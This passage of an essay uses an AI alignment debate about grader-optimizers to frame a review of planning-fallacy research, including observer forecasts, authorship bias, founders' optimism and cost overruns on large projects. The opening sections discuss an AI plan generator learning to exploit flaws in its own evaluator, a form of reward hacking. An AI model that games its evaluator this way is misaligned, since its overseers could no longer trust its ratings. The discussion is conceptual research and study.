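Shah accepted this but didn't think it settled which design was safer. If the difference lies in the agents' histories, one has to explain how an agent would get the right history, and Turner had mostly argued about how the finished agent thinks. Shah asked why the mother would end up with value-child and not with a boy who had learned to value challenges, and so took harder and harder courses and got worse and worse grades.

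Shah also argued that an agent with the right values would create hard cases for its own concepts. Suppose an agent that wants diamonds finds a cheaper way to make them that leaves some impurities. It has to decide whether the results still count as diamonds, and it will keep facing such decisions because it is always looking for cheaper methods. Charles Foster, who defended Turner's side at length, replied that an agent that really wanted diamonds would notice the danger and prefer methods whose results were clearly diamonds.

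Planners have a similar problem with the word "finished". When the academic is short of time, finishing the grant application may come to mean having a complete draft, and then a draft with most of the sections. Each looser meaning makes the timetable look more realistic, even though she hasn't set out to deceive herself. Planners have less room to loosen the meaning in studies that count a task as finished only when someone else receives it, as the thesis study did.

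Foster mainly argued that the designers of a grader-optimizer have to make it care about the evaluator's ratings and also build an evaluator that it can't exploit. An agent meant to want diamonds only has to end up wanting them. Shah thought that both difficulties arose because it is hard to judge an AI system's proposed plans accurately. By the end, Foster still found agents that want the outcome more promising, though not obviously so, and Shah said that the two had more or less converged.

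### What shaped the human plan generator

The participants argued mainly from introspection, thought experiments and a few anecdotes. Turner reported how many plans he seemed to consider, and Dai recalled his own regrets and the history of cults. None of the arguments described here draws on research into the planning fallacy, even though that research compares people's judgements of their plans with what happened. Shah had asked what standard an evaluator's errors should be measured against, and in this research the standard is the date the work was finished.

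Turner's reply to Shah suggests looking at how people learn to propose plans. If they learn mainly from how earlier plans turned out, he is probably right that their generators don't exploit their evaluators. If they learn mainly from how good a plan feels when they propose it, their generators have been trained all their lives to produce plans that their evaluators rate highly, whether or not the plans work. The second possibility is plausible. The academic feels relieved as soon as she has a plan on Friday, but she doesn't learn how it turned out until Monday, when she can blame the in-laws rather than the plan.

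A plan can be good even if its forecast is wrong, so her continued optimism after years of missed forecasts doesn't show that results have taught her little. Suppose she gets two jobs done whenever she plans four, and only one whenever she plans two. A generator that learned purely from results would keep producing four-job plans, and she would miss her forecast every weekend. To show that her generator had learned the wrong thing, we would need evidence that her plans were worse than others she could have made, not just that she finished late.

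Existing experiments give mixed evidence. Students' optimistic stories about filing their taxes misled both the students and strangers who read them, even though the mental processes that produced the students' plans had never had a chance to adapt to those strangers. This suggests that an optimistic plan can mislead almost anyone without being adapted to its author's weaknesses. However, the origami experiment suggests that what people want matters, though it can't show whether their wishes change their plans or only their judgement of them.

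Turner describes one way people could exploit their own judgement without being grader-optimizers. Suppose someone who wants both to have luxuries and to help others is tempted by a golden laptop. Their desire for luxury may lead them to think that buying it would stimulate the economy and so help people. The purchase then appeals to their altruism, although it does little for anyone else. Turner says people usually call this motivated reasoning, and he expects it to disappear in agents intelligent enough to reconcile their different desires.

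This is a considerable concession, because it means that one part of a person can produce plans that fool another part, even if the person as a whole doesn't want that. On a Friday the academic wants to go home with a clear conscience, and she also wants to get the grant. If she fills her briefcase because of the first desire, and justifies it to herself with a timetable that seems to satisfy the second by finishing the application by Sunday, then she would be exploiting her own judgement in much the way Turner describes.

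An experiment could test whether people's generators can learn in this way. Researchers could ask two groups to plan their work every week for several months, praising one group for its plans on Monday and the other for its finished work on Friday. If the feeling of having a good plan trains the generator, the first group should find its own plans increasingly convincing without getting more done. This result wouldn't show that ordinary life had already trained people this way, although people in many workplaces do praise plans and forget them within days.

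## Do people overrate a plan because it is their own?

If the academic's generator has learned what her evaluator overrates, her timetable should look better to her than to a colleague, whose judgement errs in different ways. But most of the rival views also predict some gap between planners and everyone else. They differ on which aspect of owning a plan causes it.

The academic thought of her weekend plan, chose it over other ways of spending the weekend, and will carry it out. The same person usually does all three, but doesn't have to. An architect thinks of a design, a client chooses it and a builder carries it out.

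If planners neglect past cases because they are imagining the work, people should overrate a plan most when they have to carry it out, as a builder does who must picture each day on site. Devising the plan should have a similar effect, though a stranger who studied it closely enough ought to make the same mistake. On the selection view, only choosing the plan matters, so the client who chose a design should overrate it. Van den Steen's explanation, in which honest people disagree about what will work, also depends on choice. The motivational view predicts that people will overrate a plan if they gain from an early finish, and also if they devised or chose it, provided people like to think well of their own ideas and decisions.

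If people exploit their own judgement, then when a plan fits the flaws in its author's judgement, she should still overrate it even if she has forgotten that she wrote it. If she is merely fond of her own ideas, she should find the plan less appealing once someone tells her it is a colleague's.

### What observers expect

In their fifth study, Buehler and colleagues compared students' forecasts with those of strangers who had some of the same information. The 41 students had predicted when they would finish a computer assignment due in one or two weeks. The researchers matched each student with three observers of the same sex, 123 in all. Every observer learned the student's age, sex, major and forecast, as well as the assignment's instructions and deadline. One also read the thoughts the student had written down while forecasting, another read when the student usually finished similar projects,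 and the third read both.

| | Students | Observers given thoughts | Observers given past record | Observers given both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast (days) | 5.5 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Average actual time (days) | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Average size of error (days) | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Assignments finished by the forecast time | 29% | 66% | 68% | 71% |
| Forecasters who mentioned possible problems | 10% | 59% | 34% | 37% |

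The observers' forecasts were more cautious than the students' but no more accurate. On average, the students' forecasts were 1.3 days too early and the observers' were 1.7 days too late. Because the two were three days apart, using the observers' forecasts as the standard would have made the students seem more than twice as overoptimistic as they were.

The observers knew less than the students and hadn't, for instance, seen their diaries. That should have made their forecasts less precise, but not later on average. They seem to have assumed that students leave work until the last minute. Whether they had one week or two, the students expected to finish about halfway through the time available. The observers expected them to use 73% of the time when they had one week and 84% when they had two.

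Observers also made more use of the students' past projects than the students did. Almost half of the observers mentioned these when they wrote down their thoughts, compared with one student in 41. The comparison is slightly unfair, because these students described their record only after forecasting. But Buehler and colleagues point out that other students, who had reviewed their record before forecasting, rarely mentioned it either.

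This supports the view that planners neglect past cases, but it explains only a small part of the gap. The observers who read only the students' thoughts knew nothing about their record, yet still predicted that they would take 2.5 days longer than the students themselves predicted. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the students were working out how to finish the assignment, while the observers were checking whether someone else's date was credible, which leads people to look for obstacles. If so, treating her own timetable as something to check might make the academic more cautious about it.

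Outsiders aren't always cautious, though. Strangers who read optimistic stories about filing taxes were more hopeful than the people who wrote them, and bettors in prediction markets overestimate how often other people achieve their goals. Outsiders' forecasts seem to depend a good deal on the information they have.

The study also can't show whether the kind of ownership that matters is making the plan or carrying it out, because the observers weren't doing either. Only the students could influence the result. A student who predicted finishing on Wednesday could stay up on Tuesday night to meet that deadline, so the students' forecasts might have been less accurate without that effort.

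### Forecasts made in groups

People working on a joint project see each other partly as outsiders would. Each can see that a teammate is usually late, even if the teammate can't. If planners lacked only an outsider's view, groups should make more realistic forecasts than individuals.

*Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes three studies by Buehler, Deanna Messervey and Griffin. Two followed hundreds of business students through long group projects, and the third gave people a puzzle to solve together. People's time estimates were too optimistic when they made them alone, and more so after a group discussion. This happened in the puzzle study even though the researchers had told people how long other groups took. People's notes showed that discussion turned their attention to encouraging things, such as how good they or their teammates were at the task.

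An earlier thesis, *The planning fallacy and group predictions* (Messervey, 2002), compared discussion with silent thought in three studies. In the first, people overestimated how long they would need for a puzzle. In the other two, they had an incentive and underestimated their times, and discussion made them more optimistic. The incentive in the second study was money for finishing quickly. The shift from overestimating to underestimating looks like an effect of wanting to finish early, but Messervey had also told people in the second study how long the puzzle usually took, and suspected that inexperience explained the overestimates in the first.

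Unlike the observers in Buehler and colleagues' study, these teammates were going to do the work themselves. They had also just planned it together, so the result fits both the view that imagining the work leads people to overlook past experience and the view that people believe what they hope. Group members may also want to sound keen in front of each other.

### Changing the name on an idea

Researchers can test the effect of authorship more directly by keeping an idea the same and changing only whose it is supposed to be. In three experiments, the psychologist Aiden Gregg and colleagues used a theory that none of their participants had come up with, and described it as the participant's own in some cases but not in others. Participants rated the theory again after each new piece of evidence. They rated it as more likely to be true when it was supposedly theirs.

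The effect was small. Improbable Research's *Introducing the SPOT effect* (2016) quotes differences of 0.23 to 0.34 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, someone given the theory as their own would rate it higher than someone who wasn't about 56 to 60% of the time. According to Jarrett, Gregg and colleagues thought the effect showed how readily people favour anything connected with themselves. A label alone can therefore bias people's judgement, though a theory they have just been given is very different from a plan they have spent an evening working on.

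The reverse experiment presents people's own work to them as someone else's. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) gave 237 people five logic problems. For each problem, people picked an answer and wrote an argument for it. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their own answer.

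On the fourth problem, the researchers presented each person's own answer and argument as the other participant's, and told the person that they had given a different answer. When the researchers explained this afterwards, 53% said they had noticed. Of the rest, 56% had rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones.

Trouche and colleagues ran another experiment, with 174 people, to test whether people did better simply because they were seeing the problem a second time. Participants first gave a quick answer, then saw the problem again while they wrote their argument. Most kept their first answer, and they weren't clearly more likely to drop a wrong answer (17%) than a right one (13%). But when they later saw the same arguments presented as someone else's, those who didn't notice that the arguments were their own rejected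 69% of the ones for wrong answers and 43% of the ones for right answers. Their share of right answers rose from 43% to 64%.

Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that the people who missed the trick may not have been paying much attention. They had got the problem wrong more often than those who noticed the trick. Inattention may limit how far the result generalises, but it can't easily explain the result on its own. People who absent-mindedly kept whatever answer the researchers attributed to them would have rejected good and bad arguments equally often.

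A more serious problem is that the researchers changed two things at once. Participants who had argued for one answer now believed they had given another, so their argument seemed to be someone else's and also contradicted what they took to be their own view. Trouche and colleagues think that people are lenient towards any argument whose conclusion they accept, including other people's. If so, authorship matters only because people accept their own conclusions, and the academic would be just as lenient towards a colleague's timetable if it had her desk clear by Sunday night.

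The experiments still bear on whether people exploit their own judgement. Participants could spot many of the flaws in their own arguments but didn't do so while writing them. They seem to have barely checked their arguments, rather than to have learned which flaws they would overlook. When people accept nearly any argument they produce, there isn't much for them to learn about which flaws they will miss.

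About a third of the bad arguments still persuaded the participants who wrote them when presented as someone else's. Those arguments might have suited their writers' particular weaknesses, or they might have persuaded anybody. To tell which, the researchers would have had to show the same arguments to other participants. On the unaltered problems, participants read arguments that the researchers had written, so those problems don't provide a matched comparison.

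Trouche and colleagues suggest that lazy arguing may be sensible in conversation, because people can save effort by opening with a weak argument and letting the other person point out what is wrong with it. On Friday night, the academic has nobody to tell her that proofs always take longer than a morning, so a habit that helps her in a seminar could mislead her at home.

### How creators judge their own work

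A planner can affect how a plan turns out, so it is hard to tell whether a confident planner is overrating the plan or is determined to make it work. Justin Berg avoided most of this problem in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* (2016) by asking people to judge videos of circus acts. Once an act had been filmed, its performer could no longer make it succeed by trying harder.

The 339 circus professionals in the study were 177 creators, 120 managers and 42 who did both jobs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, each watched ten videos and forecast what percentage of the public would like each act, share it and go to see it. Berg then had 13,248 members of the public each watch one video. They rated it, could share it, and could give the performers part of a small cash bonus.

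Circus creators overestimated how well their own acts would do. INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations* reports that those with strong track records made especially bad forecasts. But creators judged other people's acts more accurately than managers did, and managers were no better than laypeople. According to Lee (2016), managers tended to undervalue unusual acts, some of which were among the audience's favourites.

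In a laboratory experiment, Berg also randomly assigned people either to generate product ideas or to write criteria for judging them. Those who generated ideas were more likely to pick the best of four new products. Generating ideas therefore seems to help people judge ideas, at least when the ideas are someone else's.

The circus study is some of the better evidence that people overrate work because it is theirs, but it doesn't separate the effect of authorship from other causes. Creators chose which act to submit, so the optimizer's curse alone could have led them to overrate it. They may also have seen the act applauded by friends and fans, who would respond more warmly than a panel of strangers.

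People don't always favour the best of their own ideas, either. In five experiments, Berg (2019) asked people to rank their rough ideas by creative potential before developing them, and they tended to rank the idea with the highest potential too low. A ranking can't show whether people overrate their ideas overall, but the results suggest that people can be hopeful about their ideas without knowing which one has the most potential.

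### Founders and inventors

Founders have more at stake than students or people in laboratory experiments. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 new owners of small American businesses. The median owner worked at least 60 hours a week and had invested a little over $20,000.

On average, the owners gave their own business 8.1 chances in 10 of succeeding, and gave any business like theirs 5.9. A third said their own success was certain. 68% thought their chances were better than those of similar businesses, and 5% thought they were worse. In the earlier research that Cooper and colleagues reviewed, 50% to 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years.

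These figures aren't quite comparable. A shop sold at a profit has changed hands but hasn't failed, and the survey didn't define success. Half of the owners had also been running their business for a year or more, so they had got through some of the riskiest months. Even so, the owners' optimism had little to do with their circumstances. Education, experience, starting capital and the other factors Cooper and colleagues examined explained only about 1% of the variation in the odds of success the owners gave. Owners who had just started were as hopeful as those who had been in business for 16 months or more.

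Cooper and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate the merits of an option after choosing it, as psychologists have observed among people choosing jobs, backing political candidates and betting on horses. If so, people overrate their own plans because they chose them. But the researchers surveyed people only after the choice, so they couldn't tell whether choosing had made people more optimistic or whether optimistic people were more likely to go ahead. Suppose a thousand people think about opening a café, each café has an even chance of success, and their guesses scatter evenly around 50%. If only those who guess 70% or more go ahead, the new owners will be far too hopeful, even though nobody's guess has risen. Surveying people before and after the decision could separate the two explanations. In the experiment on house prices, people overestimated the houses they later chose even before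 choosing them.

About 64% of the owners surveyed had started their business and 30% had bought it. Cooper and colleagues did not compare the two groups. Someone who buys a restaurant has chosen it and will run it but didn't think of it, so a difference between the groups would have been some evidence that authorship matters. It wouldn't have been conclusive, because buyers can also read the old accounts.

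Some Canadian inventors paid a centre to evaluate their ideas, then ignored its advice to stop. According to *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007), 29% of those advised to stop kept spending money on the invention and 51% kept spending time on it. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014) reports follow-up data showing that this further effort had little or no value. The cautious outsiders were mostly right in this case, unlike the observers who expected students to finish later than they did.

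Still, people can carry on with a plan without expecting it to succeed. In *The Return to Independent Invention*, Åstebro (2003) examined 1,091 inventions, of which 7 to 9% reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money, but six returned more than 1,400%. A person who had bought a share in all the inventions would have earned 11.4%, more than a safe investment pays but less than risky shares have returned over the long run. Some inventors may have known that they would probably lose money but thought the small chance of a fortune was worth it.

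Others may just like inventing. Åstebro and colleagues examined whether people become and remain entrepreneurs because they like risk, are overconfident or enjoy running their own business, and concluded that none of these explanations accounts for all the evidence. For example, when researchers in China's Yangzi delta offered 700 entrepreneurs and 200 other people real choices between risky and safe payments, the two groups chose alike. In Denmark, many people who had been self-employed for at least ten years earned less than a typical employee, and some of them may have accepted lower earnings in exchange for independence.

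Optimism seems to be one reason people overrate their own plans. After being told to quit, optimistic inventors spent 166% more than pessimistic ones, while overconfidence in their own judgement made no difference. In the thesis *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, Adomdza found that the illusion of control also played a part. People with this illusion think they have more influence over events than they do, which would make a plan look better to the person who will carry it out than to anyone else.

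But the inventors were also more optimistic than the general population, which suggests that many of them are generally hopeful people. They might have been just as hopeful about a neighbour's invention. Nobody seems to have asked them, so we can't tell from the inventor data whether they overrated their ideas because the ideas were theirs.

### Identical plans under different names

A better experiment would give people identical plans under different names and then measure how the plans turned out. Researchers could ask a few hundred people to write several plans each for building and painting a bookcase. An editor would rewrite all the plans in the same plain style to make people less likely to recognise their own. A month later, each person would get four plans picked at random, two they had written and two by strangers. One plan in each pair would carry the person's own name and the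 other a stranger's. The person would forecast how long a hired worker would take to follow each plan, and hired workers would then carry out the plans.

Since a worker builds the bookcase, the forecasters can't influence the result and don't gain from an early finish. They didn't choose the plans either, so the selection view predicts no bias. If people neglect past cases whenever they read a detailed plan, they should underestimate the time for all four plans about equally. If they favour whatever is theirs, they should be too optimistic about the two plans that carry their name, including the one they didn't write.

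The most interesting result would be that people were too hopeful about plans they had actually written, even when the plans carried a stranger's name, and that other readers of those plans were not. This would mean that people write plans that suit the flaws in their own judgement. In further rounds, the researchers could let some people choose a plan and have others build the bookcase, to measure how much choosing and building each add to the optimism.

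Even that result wouldn't prove that anyone's generator had adapted to errors in their evaluator, because the two could simply share a false belief. Someone who wrongly believes that paint dries in an hour will write a plan that allows an hour for drying, and will find the same plan convincing a month later. A shared belief should make her overrate her first plan as much as her twentieth. If her generator were adapting to her evaluator's errors, the gap between her ratings and other readers' should widen as she wrote and judged more plans.

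## Is the optimism real, and does it spoil the choice between plans?

People often overestimate how long a task will take, and some psychologists think that much apparent optimism comes from faulty memories or from how researchers measure it. This challenges the rival views, which mostly assume that people are too optimistic about their own work. Even if the optimism is real, it may do little harm to the choice between plans. If the academic underestimates the time each plan will take by the same proportion, the quickest plan will still look quickest to her.

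### Forecasts that are too long

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012), in *From Origami to Software Development*, reviewed research on how long people expect tasks to take. Studies in engineering and management reported underestimates more often than overestimates, but studies in psychology didn't. In *Time Predictions* (2018), Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen put the typical error at 20 to 30% and found no general tendency towards optimism or pessimism. In software development, estimates were about right or too high for the many small jobs, but too low for projects of at least 100 work hours, which had a median overrun of about 20%. People tend to allow too much time when a delay would have unpleasant consequences, such as angry customers waiting for their food.

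These results partly reflect the tasks, because most laboratory tasks are short and involve few surprises. Forecasting hours of work also differs from forecasting a finish date, though many researchers don't distinguish the two. The academic may be right that the grant application needs six hours and still not finish by Sunday night because she spends Saturday on something else. In all of the student studies by Buehler and colleagues, students forecast dates.

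Researchers have often found that people overestimate how long short tasks take and underestimate how long long ones take. *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2008) examined tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the time for tasks under two minutes and underestimate it for longer ones, both when predicting the time and when remembering it.

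Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen warn that random error can produce some of this pattern. Suppose several people do the same job and all forecast ten hours, but by luck some take eight and others twelve. A researcher who sorts the jobs by actual time will conclude that people overestimate short jobs and underestimate long ones. If the job instead always takes ten hours and the forecasts vary from eight to twelve, a researcher who sorts by forecast will conclude the opposite.

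The Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2021* (2021), a blog post, gives a formula that fits most of the software projects its author examined:

actual time ≈ K × (estimated time)^0.9

K varies from project to project. If K is 1.3, jobs that developers expect to take one hour take about 1.3 hours, and jobs they expect to take 100 hours take about 82. So these developers underestimate short tasks and overestimate long ones, the reverse of the usual finding. But the formula predicts actual times from estimates, so random errors in the estimates would push the result in this direction anyway.

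An experimenter can avoid the problem by fixing the size of the task. When people forecast how long they would take to count stacks of paper, they were more optimistic about the larger stacks. Whether people treat a duration as long seems to depend on the other durations they are judging. In one experiment, people underestimated an interval of 0.847 seconds when it was the longest in the set and overestimated it when it was the shortest. They pulled their answers towards the middle of the range, much as Smith and Winkler advise planners to move uncertain estimates towards an average. A wish to finish early can't easily explain this, because such a wish should shorten forecasts for short tasks too.

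### Whether people remember tasks as too short

In 2005 the psychologists Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie proposed that people do consult their memories when they predict how long a task will take, but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. On this account, the academic allows two hours for the proofs because she remembers them taking two hours last time, although they took three.

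In one experiment, students who had never folded an origami rabbit expected to need 20 minutes to make three, but took 11. Other students, who gave their estimates afterwards, thought they had taken 10 minutes when they had taken 13.5. In another experiment, students who had just made three rabbits underestimated how long three more would take, by about as much as others underestimated how long they had just spent making three. The students in the first experiment who had no memories of the task were thus too pessimistic about it. If people were too optimistic because they ignored their memories, one might expect these students to have been the most optimistic.

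True figures also seem to help. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) gave people actual task durations in three experiments, and forecasts became more accurate in all three. In the third, the figure was the average time other people took. But when Buehler and colleagues merely reminded students of their past record, their forecasts didn't improve. The memory account explains this contrast, since reminding people of a record they misremember won't correct it. It doesn't explain why students lost their bias when they also had to connect the record to the task at hand, because they were still relying on memory.

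People also sometimes remember tasks as taking longer than they did. Hart, Warren and Edwards (2025), in *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days*, studied 33 students on an introductory programming course. The students reported their hours on each assignment, and software logged their keystrokes. The researchers counted gaps of up to 45 seconds between keystrokes as work and gaps of more than two hours as breaks, and used a statistical model for the gaps in between. Students overestimated their time on 78% of the 105 submissions. The median report was 1.45 hours for every hour worked, although 79% had agreed at the start that they could remember how long they worked.

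Measurement error may explain some of the excess. The log misses any thinking before the first keystroke, and students may have counted short breaks that the model left out. But about half of the reports fell outside even the widest range based on the log, from counting only the shortest gaps to counting every gap up to two hours.

Hart and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts, so the students might have remembered too many hours and still planned too few. Their result is still a problem for the memory account, which depends on people remembering tasks as shorter than they were. The assignments took a median of about five hours, so if people generally overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, these students should have underestimated. The work was difficult, though, and students with lower marks overestimated more, so the hours may have felt longer than they were.

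When the academic plans her weekend, a memory that includes breaks may be more useful than an accurate memory of the work time alone, because she will take breaks this weekend too. She also knows that she has never got to the proofs, even if she doesn't know how long they take. The memory account may explain why she allots them two hours, but not why she disregards a failure she remembers correctly.

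### Whether people are optimistic about their lives

The dispute over optimism bias in general started from comparisons with other people. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated their chance of owning a home 44% above average and their chance of having a drinking problem 58% below it. Individual students might have been right, but students as a group can't be less likely than the average student to develop a drinking problem.

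In a second study, Weinstein had students list what they thought affected their chances. Other students who read these lists became less optimistic about themselves, but still weren't realistic. Before reading them, they seem to have overlooked that their classmates also had reasons to expect good things.

Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that unbiased people could give answers like these. Suppose an illness affects 5% of people. Of every 100 people, 90 have a 3% risk and the other 10 have a 23% risk, and everyone knows both their own risk and the average. A researcher asks them to compare their risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely).

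| | People | True difference from average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 90 | −2 percentage points | −1 |
| High risk | 10 | +18 percentage points | +3 |
| Average | | 0 | −0.6 |

The true differences cancel out. For the answers to cancel out too, the ten people at high risk would have to answer +9, but the scale stops at +3. So the group looks optimistic even though everyone in it is right.

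Small samples can have a similar effect. Suppose 5% of people will get an illness and those people know it. A random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them and only a 26% chance of including more than one, the expected number. Studies this small would therefore make people look too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, even with an unlimited response scale.

If rarity produces the pattern, people should look pessimistic about rare good events, and Justin Kruger and Jeremy Burrus found in 2004 that they do. People thought themselves less likely than others to experience rare events and more likely to experience common ones, whether good or bad. Kruger and Burrus think people focus on their own chances and don't think enough about everyone else's, which would be a mistake but not optimism. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* suggests that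 people compare themselves with a typical person, who, for example, owns a car and doesn't have cancer.

In a 2013 review, James Shepperd, Weinstein and colleagues distinguished these comparisons from absolute optimism, where a person's estimate is too hopeful compared with the outcome or an objective measure of risk. Harris and Hahn's argument about comparative scales doesn't apply to the thesis students, because Buehler and colleagues compared the students' forecasts with their actual submission dates.

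A student who expects to finish in five days can be twenty days late but not twenty days early, so a few very late finishes can make the average forecast look too optimistic. But if the students had named dates they had an even chance of meeting, about half should have met them. Well under half of the thesis students did. In the think-aloud study 44% did, close enough to half that their forecasts were perhaps only a little optimistic, though the students were still far too confident in them.

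### Good news and bad news

In 2011 Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan proposed an explanation of how people could stay optimistic despite experience. They asked 19 people to estimate their risk of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery and Alzheimer's disease, told them the average risk of each, and later asked for their estimates again. People changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their own estimate than when it was higher. If people also learn about their work this way, the academic may take more notice of a Monday that goes well than of one that goes badly.

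Punit Shah, Harris, Hahn and colleagues argued in 2016 that this result, too, could come from unbiased people. One problem is that the method can misclassify good news as bad. Suppose a woman thinks the average risk of heart disease is 30%, and puts her own at 20% because she exercises. She then learns that the average is 25%. This is good news, and she sensibly lowers her estimate for herself to 17%. But 25% is higher than the 20% she first gave herself, so the method classes it as bad news, and she seems to have moved in the wrong direction.

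The opposite mistake can happen with someone whose risk is above average. But when a misfortune is rare, most people's risk is below average, so the two mistakes don't cancel out. Shah and colleagues ran five experiments, analysed the results in several ways, and found no good evidence that people favour good news. When asked about pleasant events, people even looked pessimistic.

Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that flaws in Shah and colleagues' experiments had caused the apparent pessimism. After correcting for these flaws and applying similar analyses to their own data, they reported that people still favoured good news. In 2022 Jason Burton, Harris, Shah and Hahn ran three experiments with 300 people in all, having registered their methods in advance. They asked about events that were neither good nor bad, and the usual methods still showed lopsided updating. The results also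 varied between samples and methods of analysis.

A preference for good news can't explain an asymmetry that appears when there is no good news. People may still have such a preference, but the usual experiment is a poor way to detect it, so it would be unwise to base an explanation of the academic's Mondays on its results.

### Wrong dates in the right order

Suppose the academic has three ways of writing the grant application, which would really take 5, 10 and 15 hours, and she expects them to take 3, 6 and 9. She underestimates each by 40%, but she still picks the quickest. If her generator had learned to exploit her evaluator, the error would vary more between plans, because only plans that triggered a flaw in the evaluator would gain from it. Those plans would rise to the top of her list, so she would be more likely to choose them.

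In the student studies, forecasts were too early but still told the researchers a good deal about who would finish first.

| Task | Average forecast | Average actual time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 0.77 |
| School work due to be done within a week | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 0.36 |
| Other jobs due to be done within a week | 5.0 days | 9.2 days | 0.48 |
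| School project in the think-aloud study | 6.0 days | 7.1 days | 0.81 |

The Shape of Code reports something similar for software, where estimates often account for about half of the variation in actual times. Individual developers tend to estimate consistently too high or too low, and practice doesn't make them more accurate. A consistent error would mostly preserve the order of a developer's tasks from shortest to longest.

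This is some evidence that the planning fallacy mainly makes people's predictions too hopeful overall, while leaving them in roughly the right order. People's judgement of their own plans can therefore be far too hopeful and still useful. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice. Suppose someone rates twenty plans from 1 to 20, and nineteen of the ratings are exactly right. The twentieth plan gets the top rating because it triggers a flaw in the person's judgement, and it is worth only 1. The correlation between rating and value is still 0.74, close to the figure for the thesis students, but anyone who picks the top-rated plan gets one of the two worst. Researchers would need to check how the highest-rated plans turn out, and the student studies can't show this.

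The student correlations also compare different people with different tasks. A thesis student who forecast 60 days probably had more chapters left to write than one who forecast 20, and each would have known how much was left. Knowing that is much easier than judging which of two ways of writing the same chapter would be quicker.

In the think-aloud study, deadlines made the order of finishing easier still to predict. They correlated at 0.87 with the students' forecasts and at 0.91 with their actual finishing times. Holding the deadlines constant reduces the correlation between forecast and result from 0.81 to roughly 0.09, so the students may have known little about the order in which they would finish beyond what they could infer from the deadlines. A similar calculation for the school work in the second study leaves a correlation of about 0.3. Both figures are rough because the correlations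 used to calculate them come from slightly different groups of students. The thesis had no external deadline, so its correlation of 0.77 is better evidence that people know something about their own work.

### When the order goes wrong

Some errors affect rival plans unequally. In one study, students built a Lego model in teams of two or four, and forecast their team's total working time, added up across its members. Two-person teams forecast 23 minutes and took 36, while four-person teams forecast 30 and took 53 because they spent more time coordinating. The builders were too optimistic, but their forecasts were correctly higher for the larger teams. Outside judges tended to expect the larger teams to need less total working time, so anyone who relied on them to choose the more efficient plan would have chosen the larger team.

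The error also varies with the size of the job. Suppose a software team can either build one large system or make a set of small repairs. It expects the system to take 100 hours and the repairs 110, but the system would actually take 120 and the repairs 100. Both estimates are only moderately wrong, but they lead the team to pick the slower option.

Two identical plans could get very different ratings if they were described differently or estimated in different units. Software developers gave much lower forecasts for a task when researchers called it a minor extension than when they called it new functionality. In another experiment, developers forecast an average of 45 work hours for a task when they answered in hours, and the equivalent of 88 when they answered in days.

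A generator could learn to exploit these flaws. The academic's hour-by-hour timetable might look quicker to her than the same plan written in half-days, or it might look slower, because splitting a job into parts tends to lengthen the total forecast. But the researchers chose the wording and units in these experiments, so they didn't test whether people's own plans gradually come to exploit these flaws. To test that, they could let developers describe their own tasks over several months and see whether "minor extension" becomes more common while the tasks stay the same size.

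### Deciding whether to start

Even an error that is the same for every plan can do harm, because one of the options is usually to do nothing. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of a couple deciding whether to repaint their kitchen cabinets. If they remember that the doors have to come off and that the wood needs sanding, priming and three coats of paint, they may say that the old colour is fine. They are more likely to start if they think the job will take hardly any time.

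Suppose the couple would give up at most three weekends for a new kitchen. They expect the job to take two weekends with a brush or three with a roller, but either method actually takes twice as long. They correctly choose the brush, then spend four weekends on a job they wouldn't have started if they had known how long it would take.

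## Large projects: do proposers deceive themselves or their funders?

People who propose a railway usually spend someone else's money and may get what they want as soon as the work begins, whereas the couple who underestimate the work of repainting their kitchen lose their own weekends. If the railway then costs far more than its proposers said, they may have deceived themselves or their funders. It is also possible that they deceived nobody, and the railway won approval because an honest estimate happened to be too low.

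### How large the errors are

In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) compared the estimated and actual costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types. They used the estimate available when decision makers committed to each project, and adjusted for inflation.

| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Share that overran by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
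| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |

Only about half of the projects (5,596) cost more than their estimates. The averages are high because some of these projects far exceeded them. IT projects, for example, have a much higher average overrun than rail projects, although a smaller share of IT projects overran by more than 50%.

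Delays seem more common than overspending. According to *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of a book by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, 91.5% of projects go over budget, over schedule or both.

Forecasts of benefits are wrong too, though usually by less. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) examined 2,062 public projects. On average, rail lines carried 34% fewer passengers than forecast, dams delivered 11% less, and roads fell short by only 4%.

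### What a heavy tail does to a budget

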